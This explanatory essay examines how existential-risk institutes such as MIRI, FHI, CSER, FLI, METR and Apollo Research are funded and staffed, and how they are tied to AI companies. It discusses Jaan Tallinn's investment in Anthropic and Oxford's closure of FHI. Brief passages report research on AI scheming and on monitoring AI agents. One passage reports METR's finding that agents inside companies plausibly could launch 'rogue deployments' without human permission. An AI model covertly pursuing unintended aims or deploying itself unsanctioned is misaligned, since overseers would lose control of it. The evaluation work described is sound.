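# How existential-risk research institutes are funded and staffed, and how they stand towards AI companies

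## What the institutes are and how they can be tied to AI companies

An existential risk is a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its future prospects. The examples usually given are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI systems that escape human control. Since about 2000, a small number of research institutes have specialized in these risks. Some belong to universities, others are independent charities, and a newer group tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Most of the institutes are funded mainly by donations.

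Much of this work now concerns AI. A few frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, own the most capable models. Some of the institutes' main donors own shares in such companies, researchers move between the institutes and the companies, and institutes need a company's permission to examine its unreleased models. Readers may reasonably wonder whether these connections influenced an institute's warnings or reassurances.

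### The kinds of institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the oldest of the institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for AI. Its original aim was to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. As Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, MIRI turned to the dangers of AGI in 2005, after its staff realised that AGI could do great harm, including causing human extinction. MIRI is an independent nonprofit and not part of a university. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, is also an independent nonprofit, but it campaigns and makes grants as well.

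Two of the best-known institutes were founded at universities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in the mid-2000s, and it ran until 2024. The philosopher Huw Price, the cosmologist Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, according to the university's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*. A university gives such a centre a legal home and academic standing, but the centre may still have to raise its own money. CSER says in *Support us* that none of its work would be possible without donors.

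Evaluators are outside institutes or firms that test AI models or review a company's safety claims. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what AI agents can do on a computer and studies whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research looks for what it calls scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its makers did not intend. Apollo started under a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that lends a project its legal status. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose in its charter (Apollo Research, 2026).

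A few large funders support the institutes. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the biggest in AI safety. Most of the money it directs comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving argues that the field needs more philanthropic funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes largely from Jaan Tallinn, also appears regularly on donor lists.

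Many of these donors, and many of the staff they pay for, came from effective altruism, a movement that uses reasoning and evidence to work out which ways of helping others do the most good. Some of its members are also longtermists, who believe that improving the distant future is among the most important moral tasks today. They argue that lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save, on average, 8,000 of the eight billion people now alive. If humanity's survival would also allow a trillion people to live later, the same reduction would add an average of a million future lives, so most of the expected benefit lies in the future. Critics doubt that anyone can estimate such probabilities, or that possible people should count like actual ones.

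One can worry about extinction without accepting any of that, since the deaths of everyone now alive would be bad enough. FLI says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it is not affiliated with effective altruism. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) treats it as an oversimplification to picture all AI safety researchers as committed longtermists. Definitions of the subject also vary. The University of Cambridge, in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens the existence of the whole species, and says CSER also studies global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy used "global catastrophic risks", the broader term, for risks bad enough to worsen humanity's very long-term course, which could include a dramatic slowdown in the improvement of living standards.

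### Five ties

An institute can have five kinds of ties to AI companies: donations, donations funded by company shares, people, access to models, and paid work. A rough way to judge how much a tie matters is to ask what the institute would lose without it.

A gift is money given without any service in return. It can come from a company, its employees or a private donor. FLI says in *Finances* that it does not accept donations from Big Tech, and METR cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier said in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

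When an institute loses a gift, it can pay fewer salaries, and how many fewer depends on who else is giving. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, lists donations it has received of $70,000 or more in *Funders*. The dollar amounts listed since June 2022 add up to roughly $50 million, of which about $48 million came from Coefficient Giving, including $22.7 million in October 2026. FLI is far less exposed to the loss of a donor. In 2021 the programmer Vitalik Buterin gave it a large unconditional donation. Part of that became an endowment, a capital sum that an institute invests and draws on, so no current donor could close FLI by withdrawing support.

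Neither Coefficient Giving nor Tallinn is an AI company, so their gifts can link an institute to one only through what the people behind the money own. In venture capital, a young company that spends more than it earns sells new shares to investors. If an investor pays $1 million for one per cent of a company, the whole company is valued at $100 million. If later investors buy in at a valuation of $10 billion, the first investor's stake is worth $100 million on paper, or somewhat less because each issue of new shares reduces the percentage that earlier investors hold. The first investor can then sell to someone else or wait until the company lists on a stock exchange.

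An investor who donates a fixed fraction of such wealth could fund nearly a hundred times as much research as before, but would have to cut back just as steeply if the valuation fell. Tallinn invested early in Anthropic. He also co-founded CSER, sits on the board of the Future of Life Institute and gave Epoch AI $600,000 in January 2025. If his shares became worthless, institutes that had never dealt with Anthropic could lose future grants.

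Institutes can hold shares themselves. Epoch AI invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks because it expects any gains to come in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but it gives an organisation that measures AI progress a financial interest in that progress. Apollo Research has sold shares in itself. The investment firm 50Y led its first round, and the investors gain if demand grows for Apollo's tools for monitoring AI agents. As a safeguard, Apollo reserves a board seat for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations.

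The third tie is through people who move between research organizations and AI companies, or belong to both. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei each led the safety team at OpenAI for a time. After 2020 Amodei left to start Anthropic, while Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR later grew. Barnes had also worked at OpenAI. Some researchers have academic and company affiliations at the same time. Kasirzadeh's paper with Gyevnár, for example, lists her under both Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind. An institute that cut itself off from such people would lose recruits and a good deal of knowledge about how the companies work. Institutes already have to compete for them, and Barnes named the soaring pay at AI companies as one reason METR's hiring depends on its fundraising.

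Access can also tie an institute to a company. Outsiders can study a released model, but only its developer can let them examine an unreleased one or read internal records. For a pilot study in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the text a model produces while working towards an answer). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), one of its researchers also spent some weeks inside Anthropic, testing the software that the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR also receives free tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of a model. Without this access and the free tokens, METR could still test public models, later and at its own expense, but it could not have done the pilot study.

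The institutes disagree on principle about paid work, the last of the five. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies. Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay. It generally asks those it works for to pay the market rate, but never on terms that depend on the result. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, also charges, because it believes free work would amount to a charitable subsidy for a private company, as it explains in *We are committed to transparency*. It limits revenue from for-profit AI developers to a tenth of its total so that it could survive losing all of it. Free tokens also have value, and a company can withdraw them as easily as it can end a contract, so METR's position is less pure than it looks.

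The table compares eight institutes. The information on FHI and MIRI comes from Campos and Schiff's history, and the rest comes mainly from what the institutes publish about themselves.

| Institute | Legal form | Known main funders | Known ties to AI companies | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Centre at the University of Oxford, closed in 2024 | Open Philanthropy, among others | Shared ideas: company researchers use concepts it developed | Campos and Schiff, history to 2023 |
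| CSER | Centre at the University of Cambridge | Donors, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund (over $200,000 by June 2022) | Co-founder Tallinn invested in Anthropic | CSER, December 2024; fund's total from the EA Forum, June 2022 |
| MIRI | Independent nonprofit | Private donors, with Peter Thiel in the lead early on; later also Open Philanthropy | Thiel was the first investor in DeepMind | Campos and Schiff, history to 2023 |
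| FLI | US charity with an endowment | Buterin; Elon Musk gave early money for research grants | Refuses AI company gifts; board member Tallinn invested in Anthropic | Future of Life Institute, undated |
| METR | Nonprofit | The Audacious Project, foundations, individuals, the UK's AI Security Institute | Free tokens and model access; no company money | METR, November 2026 |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Investors led by 50Y; some philanthropy | Asks for market-rate fees from those it works for, AI companies included | Apollo Research, January 2026; fees, November 2025 |
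| Epoch AI | Nonprofit | Coefficient Giving | Projects with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic; owns AI stocks | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| FAR.AI | US charity | Philanthropic donors, unnamed on its policy page | Paid consulting, up to 10% of revenue | FAR.AI, undated, with filings for 2022 to 2024 |

### What a tie can change

A tie can distort an institute's agenda, meaning the set of questions it studies, even if all its conclusions are sound. If a donor pays only for research on whether future AI systems might escape control, each paper may be excellent, but the public will still hear little about, say, biased hiring software.

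Agendas in this area differ a great deal. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 3,555 papers, half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety researchers. The ethics papers had long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while the safety papers mostly tried to anticipate risks from capabilities AI systems might develop. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a language model rate how far each paper engaged with the other field, and its ratings put 95.4 per cent of the papers in the disengagement category. They did not test whether money caused the split, and researchers who find different problems important would be divided even without donors.

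Ties can affect research in two ways. One is a pressure effect, in which researchers change or withhold a finding because of a tie. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out of the pilot study, is unusually frank about something close to this. METR writes that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the study's design and smaller judgement calls. Participants could drop out silently, METR set a fairly high bar for contesting passages that participants wanted removed, and it sometimes held back an unflattering claim.

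METR says that the claims it held back were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment, and a careful editor might have cut them anyway. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR stands by its conclusions, including the unflattering one that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission. The pressure therefore seems to have affected minor points more than the main conclusions, although outsiders must rely mostly on METR's own account.

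In a selection effect, ties determine which researchers and questions get support, without anyone changing their mind. If a funder believes that AI companies can make their systems safe, and therefore backs the ten applicants who agree, the published literature will lean the funder's way even though all ten report their findings honestly. Campos and Schiff describe a mechanism of this sort when they write that Open Philanthropy's large and sustained funding let it express its strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels.

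Selection is much harder to detect than pressure. Pressure can be detected by comparing a draft with the published version, or a researcher's work before and after a tie began. These comparisons don't reveal selection, because detecting it would require knowing who applied for money and failed to get it, and what they would have written if funded.

A conflict of interest is not enough to demonstrate either effect. It is a situation in which someone's private interest could bias a judgement they owe to others, whether or not it does. The fullest account comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers have long taken money from drug companies. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* distinguishes a primary interest, such as the integrity of research, from secondary ones such as income, professional advancement or favours to friends. The conflict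 is the risk that a secondary interest will get too much weight, so it exists even if the person never gives way. Likewise, under MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy*, a conflict does not imply that a researcher has done wrong, and the university can often manage it and let the research go ahead.

The National Academies reject two answers that people often give when told they have a conflict of interest: that their record shows they can be trusted, and that critics should judge the work and ignore the finances. Outsiders can rarely establish someone's motives, and the influence may be unconscious, so even a sincere denial proves little. Most people who rely on the work cannot check it, and the few who can may do so only after the harm is done. In AI, this argument about checking is strong for tests of unreleased models, which nobody else can rerun. It is weaker where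 an institute publishes its data and methods, because sceptics can then look for errors themselves.

Some apparent conflicts of interest are conflicts between two legitimate duties. FAR.AI often cannot comment on its tests of clients' unreleased models because it signs confidentiality agreements with those clients. It has a duty to protect their information, but also a duty to be open with the public. The National Academies would call this a conflict of obligation, and FAR.AI would face it even if it did the work for free.

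## Early donors who also invested in AI companies

The first institutes depended on a few people who had grown rich in technology, some of whom also invested in companies trying to build advanced AI. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, did both. He backed MIRI when it was still the Singularity Institute, and he joined its advisory board. According to Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, an unsigned profile, he offered in February 2006 to match other donors' gifts dollar for dollar up to $100,000, and in May 2007 he provided half of another $400,000 in matching funds. He reportedly thought that a technological singularity, meaning runaway growth in machine intelligence, would be desirable, so fear was probably not his only motive.

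MIRI's *Top Contributors*, which runs to April 2026, lists a total of $1,627,000 from his foundation. MIRI counts the foundation among its past supporters, meaning that it gave less than $500 in the last five years. Jaan Tallinn's gifts, together with the matching money they attracted, come to almost the same amount, $1,631,447. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances, has added about $3.4 million.

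Tallinn came across Yudkowsky's writing in 2008, according to *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel*, an account of a Wall Street Journal profile by the Estonian public broadcaster ERR. He remained sceptical until March 2009, when he and Yudkowsky talked for four hours at a San Francisco airport restaurant, as he recalled in a 2023 interview for Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. By 2011 he was telling Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei that he put the chance of dying in an AI catastrophe at ten per cent or more. Both later joined Anthropic's leadership. Tallinn helped to start CSER in 2012 and FLI in 2014.

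FLI received money from two other people who made fortunes in technology, Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin. Musk also helped start OpenAI, which was at first a nonprofit. Buterin, whose wealth comes from the cryptocurrency Ethereum, has also given MIRI $5.4 million, more than Thiel's foundation and Tallinn have given it combined.

### Investments in DeepMind and Anthropic

DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, was the first company to declare that it meant to develop AGI. Campos and Schiff recount that its founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met Thiel through Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, who was by then warning about AGI. Thiel, who was MIRI's main donor, became DeepMind's first investor.

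Tallinn invested early in DeepMind too and became a director. Google bought the company in 2014, and *Jaan Tallinn*, a short biography from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, describes him as a former investor and former director. He offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI and regularly met Amodei and others there, but he put no money in.

When Tallinn heard during the pandemic that Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start a company, he got in touch at once. On 28 May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a Series A, a young company's first large round of investment. Tallinn led the round, which usually means negotiating the terms that the other investors accept. Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt (the former chief executive of Google) and several others also invested.

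Estimates of Anthropic's value at that point vary. *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025), in the Estonian business daily Äripäev, gives $623 million. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* gives about $461 million, citing the data firm PitchBook. The gap is too large to be explained by whether the valuation includes the $124 million of new money, since adding that to $461 million gives only $585 million.

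Tallinn was not a director of Anthropic, though some accounts say he was. He told Semafor that instead of taking a board seat himself, he had argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who was then working at Open Philanthropy, because he wanted someone on the board who shared his worries. Muehlhauser joined the board and later left it. Other accounts say Tallinn was an observer, someone who attends board meetings without a vote. SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*, a conference biography, lists his former DeepMind directorship and no post at Anthropic, but a biography might omit an observer role, so it does not rule this out.

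Tallinn invested in Anthropic again in 2022, in a $580 million round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Forbes estimates that Tallinn invested a total of about $60 million through his firm Metaplanet, according to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at $83 a share, which made his holding worth $15.6 billion, about 260 times what he had paid.

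The company's value had grown far more than that, by a factor of about 2,400, from $623 million to roughly $1.5 trillion at the listing. Tallinn's money grew more slowly because he invested some of it at the higher 2022 price, and because later share issues reduced his percentage. Forbes now puts his stake at 1.15 per cent. His exact holding is not public, so all these figures for it are estimates.

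### Tallinn's case for investing

Critics have often asked Tallinn why he invests in a technology that he thinks could kill everyone. He has answered in interviews and, at more length, in an online discussion with people who thought that Anthropic had made the race to build AI worse. He described his policy there as, roughly, "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He added that Moskovitz and FLI follow much the same policy. His reasons come down to three claims:

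1. The company would have found the money anyway.
2. An investor who worries about AI has some influence over the company.
3. The returns can pay for safety work.

These claims support one another less well than they seem to. If the company would have developed the same way without Tallinn, his investment did no harm, any return he gives away is a pure gain, and he doesn't need influence over the company to justify investing. But if his presence did change the company, the justification depends on whether it changed for the better.

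Tallinn says that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds. He thinks that if he had not invested in Anthropic, venture capitalists would probably have financed it from the start, perhaps at a higher valuation, as they did with several other companies founded by people from OpenAI. Schmidt's investment in the first round suggests that Anthropic could have raised money from ordinary technology investors, and Google had invested $300 million by early 2023. Even one of Tallinn's critics in the discussion accepted that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars from venture capitalists before ChatGPT came out.

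The critics dispute whether money was all he supplied. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-time writer on AI risk, turned down an invitation to invest in the same round. He did not want to signal that starting another AI company was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough. He also feared that owning shares would bias him in the company's favour. As he remembers it, Anthropic had invited a number of people from effective altruism and related circles to invest, apparently to gain their implicit endorsement.

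Another participant went further, arguing that most of Anthropic's early talent joined because people known for their concern about safety seemed to approve of the company, and that a very large part of its value therefore depends on that approval. By his argument, a venture capitalist could have supplied the money Tallinn invested, but not his reputation for caring about safety.

Tallinn partly concedes this. He says that the risk of signalling approval made him hesitate, and that he discussed it with Yudkowsky and with Nate Soares of MIRI around that time. He finds it plausible, though he isn't sure, that pointing to like-minded investors helped Anthropic recruit its first employees. Still, he does not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest. Nobody in the discussion had good evidence on whether the investors helped with recruitment. An employee who joined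 in 2021 wrote that Anthropic had looked like an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well, but did not mention the investors. Asking the first few dozen employees why they joined would provide better evidence than further argument, but the interviewer would have to be someone they had no reason to please.

The reasoning also has a problem when several investors use it. Suppose ten worried investors each notice that the other nine could fill the gap if they declined. Each can truthfully say that their own money makes no difference, so all ten invest. If all ten had declined, the company would have had to look for money elsewhere, perhaps on worse terms. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky helped develop, deals with such cases by telling people to choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. Tallinn acknowledged that from this point of view the criticism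 of his investing is fair. Wei Dai, however, doubts that people think alike closely enough for the theory to apply to them, and he gave more ordinary reasons for his own refusal to invest.

The claim about influence dates from Tallinn's early years as an investor, when he put more than $100 million into more than 100 startups. He told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", meaning that each share he bought was one an indifferent investor could not buy. He has also said that he invests in AI companies simply to be there and talk to people.

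His account of Anthropic's founding fits this idea. He thinks Amodei and the other founders did not want venture capital's profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. That suggests it mattered who the investors were, which supports the case for influence but weakens the claim that Anthropic would have been much the same without him. Both claims can be true if the amount of money was replaceable but the character of the investors was not. But that agrees with the critics, who think Anthropic gained credibility from the character of its investors.

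An investor can also have very little formal power. Wei Dai recalls that he would have invested through a special purpose vehicle, a company that pools several people's money and holds the shares for them. Its manager, who was not known for worrying much about AI risk, would have held all the votes. Tallinn led the round, so he was surely in a better position, but he had no board seat, and his percentage stake shrank with almost every later round.

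In 2023, FLI published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of more powerful AI. Neither Anthropic nor the other AI companies Tallinn had funded signed it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company has a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn was still disappointed with his influence over the companies. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor, complaining that people at the companies were worried in private but avoided doing anything about it in public.

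Tallinn said that Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than any other AI company he had seen, and that it had held back its chatbot Claude to deal with safety concerns. He probably deserves little credit for this. Amodei and his colleagues had left OpenAI partly because they thought it too careless about safety, so they would probably have been more cautious than their rivals whoever invested in them. When Tallinn defended his policy in the online discussion, his main reasons were the founders' easy access to money and what he could do with the returns, rather than influence.

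The argument from returns is that Tallinn can give more when he is richer, and that his investments are a hedge, as Epoch AI's AI stocks are. They make money when AI advances quickly, which is when he thinks his donations are needed most.

Investing in AI companies as a hedge against dangerous AI only makes sense if the investment does not make dangerous AI more likely. Money invested in a company's first funding round pays for researchers and computers. An investor who wanted only the returns could instead buy shares in listed chip or software companies from other shareholders, and the companies would receive none of the money. Had Tallinn done this, his gain would almost certainly have been much smaller than 260-fold, and he would have had less to give away. Whether the larger gain was worth it depends on how much his investment sped up AI, which in turn depends on whether someone else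 would have invested in his place. When a critic asked whether the safety work he had paid for made up for the development he had helped to finance, Tallinn agreed that this was an open question. He called the general problem "sign uncertainty", meaning that one cannot tell whether an action does more good than harm.

Tallinn also probably did not invest in 2021 for the returns. People familiar with the investment told CNBC that he did not expect it to make a profit, NDTV Profit reports. If they are right, he first invested to support a company that took safety seriously, and the argument from returns became important only once there were large returns. The argument may still be sound, but its timing is a reason to be a little wary of it.

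Tallinn has given about $170 million to AI safety, according to ERR, which cites his own published list. That is nearly three times what he invested in Anthropic, too much to be a token donation made as cover. It is also only about one per cent of what his Anthropic shares were worth at the listing, though this comparison is slightly unfair because shares in a private company are hard to sell. He cited this difficulty, along with cryptocurrency prices, when a critic brought up grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators had wanted to make but could not. Äripäev put his fortune at €474 million in its 2024 ranking of rich Estonians, and Forbes put it at just over $20 billion in November 2026.

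He cannot sell the Anthropic shares yet, because early shareholders have to wait some months after a listing. Once he can, giving away a tenth of his holding would provide about $1.6 billion at the listing price, nine times the total on his list so far. His best argument for having invested therefore rests mostly on donations he has promised and will soon be able to make.

### What Tallinn has said and funded since

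The critics also worried that investors would find it hard to speak freely. One argued that someone who publicly calls a company bad for the world will at least lose the chance to invest in its later funding rounds, and that investors are generally expected to keep quiet, even if no one says so. Investors also have a financial reason not to support a law that would lower the value of their shares, and they spend time among people who have every reason to win them over. A participant on the other side thought anyone could invest and announce that it was no endorsement, since the sums were trivial compared with the company's other funding.

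Tallinn's record does not fit the prediction of silence. In the 2023 interview, he said he was not sure Anthropic should be working with such dangerous systems, and added, "I'm not sure if anyone should be." He also called on governments to cap the computing power that companies may use to train new models. A strict cap would have badly hurt Anthropic and the value of his shares in it.

Three years later, with far more to lose, he was still warning about AI. In September 2026 he took his warning to the UN General Assembly, according to ERR News' *WSJ*, an English summary of the same profile. "We are racing to build a technology that could end humanity," he said in a statement, and he urged people to speak up about reckless development. The words ERR News quotes do not single out any company. His friends say he still believes a less careful investor would have taken his place at Anthropic.

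Tallinn's outspokenness does not prove the critics wrong about other investors. He was rich and well known before he bought the shares, and he had been giving the same warning for a decade. An investor who needed the next funding round, or whose standing depended on Anthropic's goodwill, might behave differently. We also cannot tell whether Tallinn would rank Anthropic as high among AI companies, or rank them at all, if he owned none of it.

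Someone can invest in an industry and ask governments to restrain it without contradicting themselves, just as they can support higher taxes without voluntarily paying more. But the comparison works only if the investor's withdrawal would have changed very little, and Tallinn and his critics still disagree about that.

Tallinn's giving is consistent with his speeches. Apart from FLI, he serves on the board of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, according to Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn*. NFX's *Investing Profile*, an entry in an investor database, lists him as a June 2025 backer of LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio set up to develop safer kinds of AI. Schmidt, who had joined him in Anthropic's first round, was another backer. Because LawZero is a nonprofit, Tallinn's contribution was presumably a gift, although the database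 lists it with his investments.

Tallinn has also published priorities for his grants, and several of them would restrict AI companies. They include laws to make developers liable for harm, certificates for data centres, speed limits on AI development and a global off-switch. A critic in the online discussion called these too soft. He thought most were complicated enough for companies to find loopholes in, and he suspected that companies would go along with the procedures and undermine them later. He suggested that Tallinn pay for local campaigns against new data centres instead.

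This criticism is about which methods work, and someone with no shares in AI companies might also prefer liability law to a protest outside a building site. Tallinn's priorities don't look like those of an investor protecting his holdings, since a working off-switch would seriously threaten any AI company's value. He replied that the list was more than a year old and badly needed updating, and he passed the criticism on to the people drafting the new one.

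## University institutes and the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

Donors such as Tallinn can pay for research on existential risk, but someone has to employ the researchers and give them a place to work. Universities did this for FHI and CSER. Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024, although the institute had never managed to spend a large part of its biggest grant.

Oxford has said very little about FHI's decline, and most of what the public knows comes from two accounts. Anders Sandberg, one of FHI's first researchers, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), and admits that the report is not unbiased. Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* is more independent, though it appeared in Asterisk, a magazine that receives money from FHI's main funder, Open Philanthropy.

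### What a university provides and controls

A new institute benefits from its university's name. When FHI began, existential risk was not an established academic subject, and an invitation from Oxford probably got the attention of people who would have ignored one from an unknown charity. A university also gives an institute access to students. From 2018, FHI paid for doctoral scholarships at Oxford in subjects from law to zoology and encouraged the students to contribute to its research.

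In return, the host university controls an institute's hiring, money and contracts. FHI belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, so its staff were employed on the university's pay scale, and academics from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels. Some early hires therefore had to be people whose work the wider faculty could understand. According to Sandberg's report, senior researchers from other disciplines were nearly impossible to hire. Pablo (2024) reposted the report as *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists.

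Donors' money also had to pass through the faculty. Carrick Flynn, who worked in FHI's administration, needed 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. FHI's staff jokingly called this amount of work "the Oxford" and used it as a unit.

Short contracts gave the faculty even more power over FHI. Because dismissing people is very hard at Oxford, FHI hired staff for two or three years at a time and offered an extension to perhaps 30 per cent. Sandberg defends this as a way to take a chance on unusual candidates. It also meant the faculty could later close the institute without dismissing anyone, by letting the contracts run out.

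### From a three-year project to £13.3 million

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist. Martin had just given Oxford more than £70 million, at the time the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid for a few staff at FHI for three years. The school created with Martin's gift granted FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, and another £1.2 million over the next two years.

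By Sandberg's count, the Martin School supplied 60 per cent of FHI's funding up to 2016. Private donors supplied 20 per cent, and so did Amlin, a company that insures other insurers. The count seems to leave out research grants, since the European Union and the European Research Council also paid for projects.

In its early years, FHI had little money and only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They took on work that other people wanted done, including an EU project on the ethics of human enhancement, and spent their remaining time on the questions they cared about most. Amlin paid £0.9 million for research on whether insurers were creating a shared risk by relying on the same catastrophe models. Sandberg calls this work useful but "not a natural fit". FHI's funders therefore influenced its agenda well before AI safety became its main subject, and its staff complained about it.

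Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller about the dangers of AI far more capable than people, made fundraising much easier. FHI's researchers received $1.8 million from FLI's first round of grants in 2015. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £1,620,452, then worth $1,995,425 (*Future of Humanity Institute*, 2017). FHI was spending about £1 million a year. It planned to use £1 million of the grant to raise its unrestricted reserves from £327,000 to £1.327 million, so that it could offer people jobs without waiting to hear about the next grant. It planned to spend the rest on junior staff.

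Open Philanthropy also worried that extra money might achieve less and less, because it thought that much of FHI's best work came from Bostrom, whose own research already had funding, and that he gave junior researchers little guidance. It counted FHI's technical collaboration with Google DeepMind as a strength because DeepMind was one of the leading AI developers. Closeness to an AI company was therefore one of several reasons for the grant.

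Open Philanthropy made a second grant, of £13.3 million, in 2018. It was the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history and would have funded FHI for about 13 years at its 2017 rate of spending. Much of it went unspent because, Sandberg says, the faculty lacked the administrative capacity to hire people and later stopped FHI from hiring.

### The freeze

FHI grew to about 40 staff just before the pandemic. By then it was larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff were not philosophers. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was much-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. Ough thinks this mismatch grew once FHI attracted money that came with fewer obligations. If he is right, Open Philanthropy's generous funding weakened FHI's position at Oxford in one respect, because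 the institute had less need to produce work the faculty would value.

In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. The faculty occasionally relaxed the hiring freeze after negotiation, but junior researchers left as their contracts ended, and by June 2022 FHI's staff had shrunk to its 2017 size.

Neither the faculty nor the university has publicly explained the freeze. Former staff told Ough they believed it was meant to stifle their work, and several said relations had worsened after a new chair took over the faculty in 2018. The chair declined to comment.

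The faculty's known complaints were mostly small. FHI's staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without filling in risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. None of these problems would justify closing an institute, but each made work for someone in a small faculty office.

FHI's complaints were more serious. Jan Kulveit, who led a Covid forecasting project there during the first wave, wanted to extend it worldwide and had an offer of philanthropic funding. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

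FHI then asked Open Philanthropy to lobby the vice-chancellor, who runs the university, for more autonomy for the institute. Staff told Ough that this was badly received. Open Philanthropy had given the faculty its largest donation ever, but could not get the faculty to loosen its rules and may have annoyed it by trying.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticized his management. He wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom thought it was well-meant but said it "set us back administratively by about a year".

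### The 1996 email and the closure

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist who had become a critic of the movement, had found an old email of his and that it was about to become public. Bostrom published it himself, with an apology. He had sent it to an online mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. In it he said he believed that black people were less intelligent than white people, and he used a racial slur to illustrate how most people would hear that claim.

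In his apology, Bostrom called the email disgusting and repudiated it completely. He blamed unequal access to education, nutrition and health care for some differences in cognitive ability, and said that whether genes also played a part was outside his expertise. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology. Torres and other critics treated both the email and the apology as evidence that longtermism was motivated by eugenics. Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, reported the closure under the headline *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*. The email is weak evidence about the motives of a movement with many other founders, but it damaged FHI's reputation at a bad time.

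The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he went back to work. Late that year the faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff.

The email cannot have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before anyone outside the old mailing list was discussing the email. It is harder to tell whether the email influenced the decision on contracts. Bostrom says he asked the university and was told that it had not, and that Oxford lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. Oxford hasn't contradicted him, but in its public statement it said only that it regularly reviews how it organizes research and decided to close the institute after such a review. It also recognized FHI's "important contribution" to the field.

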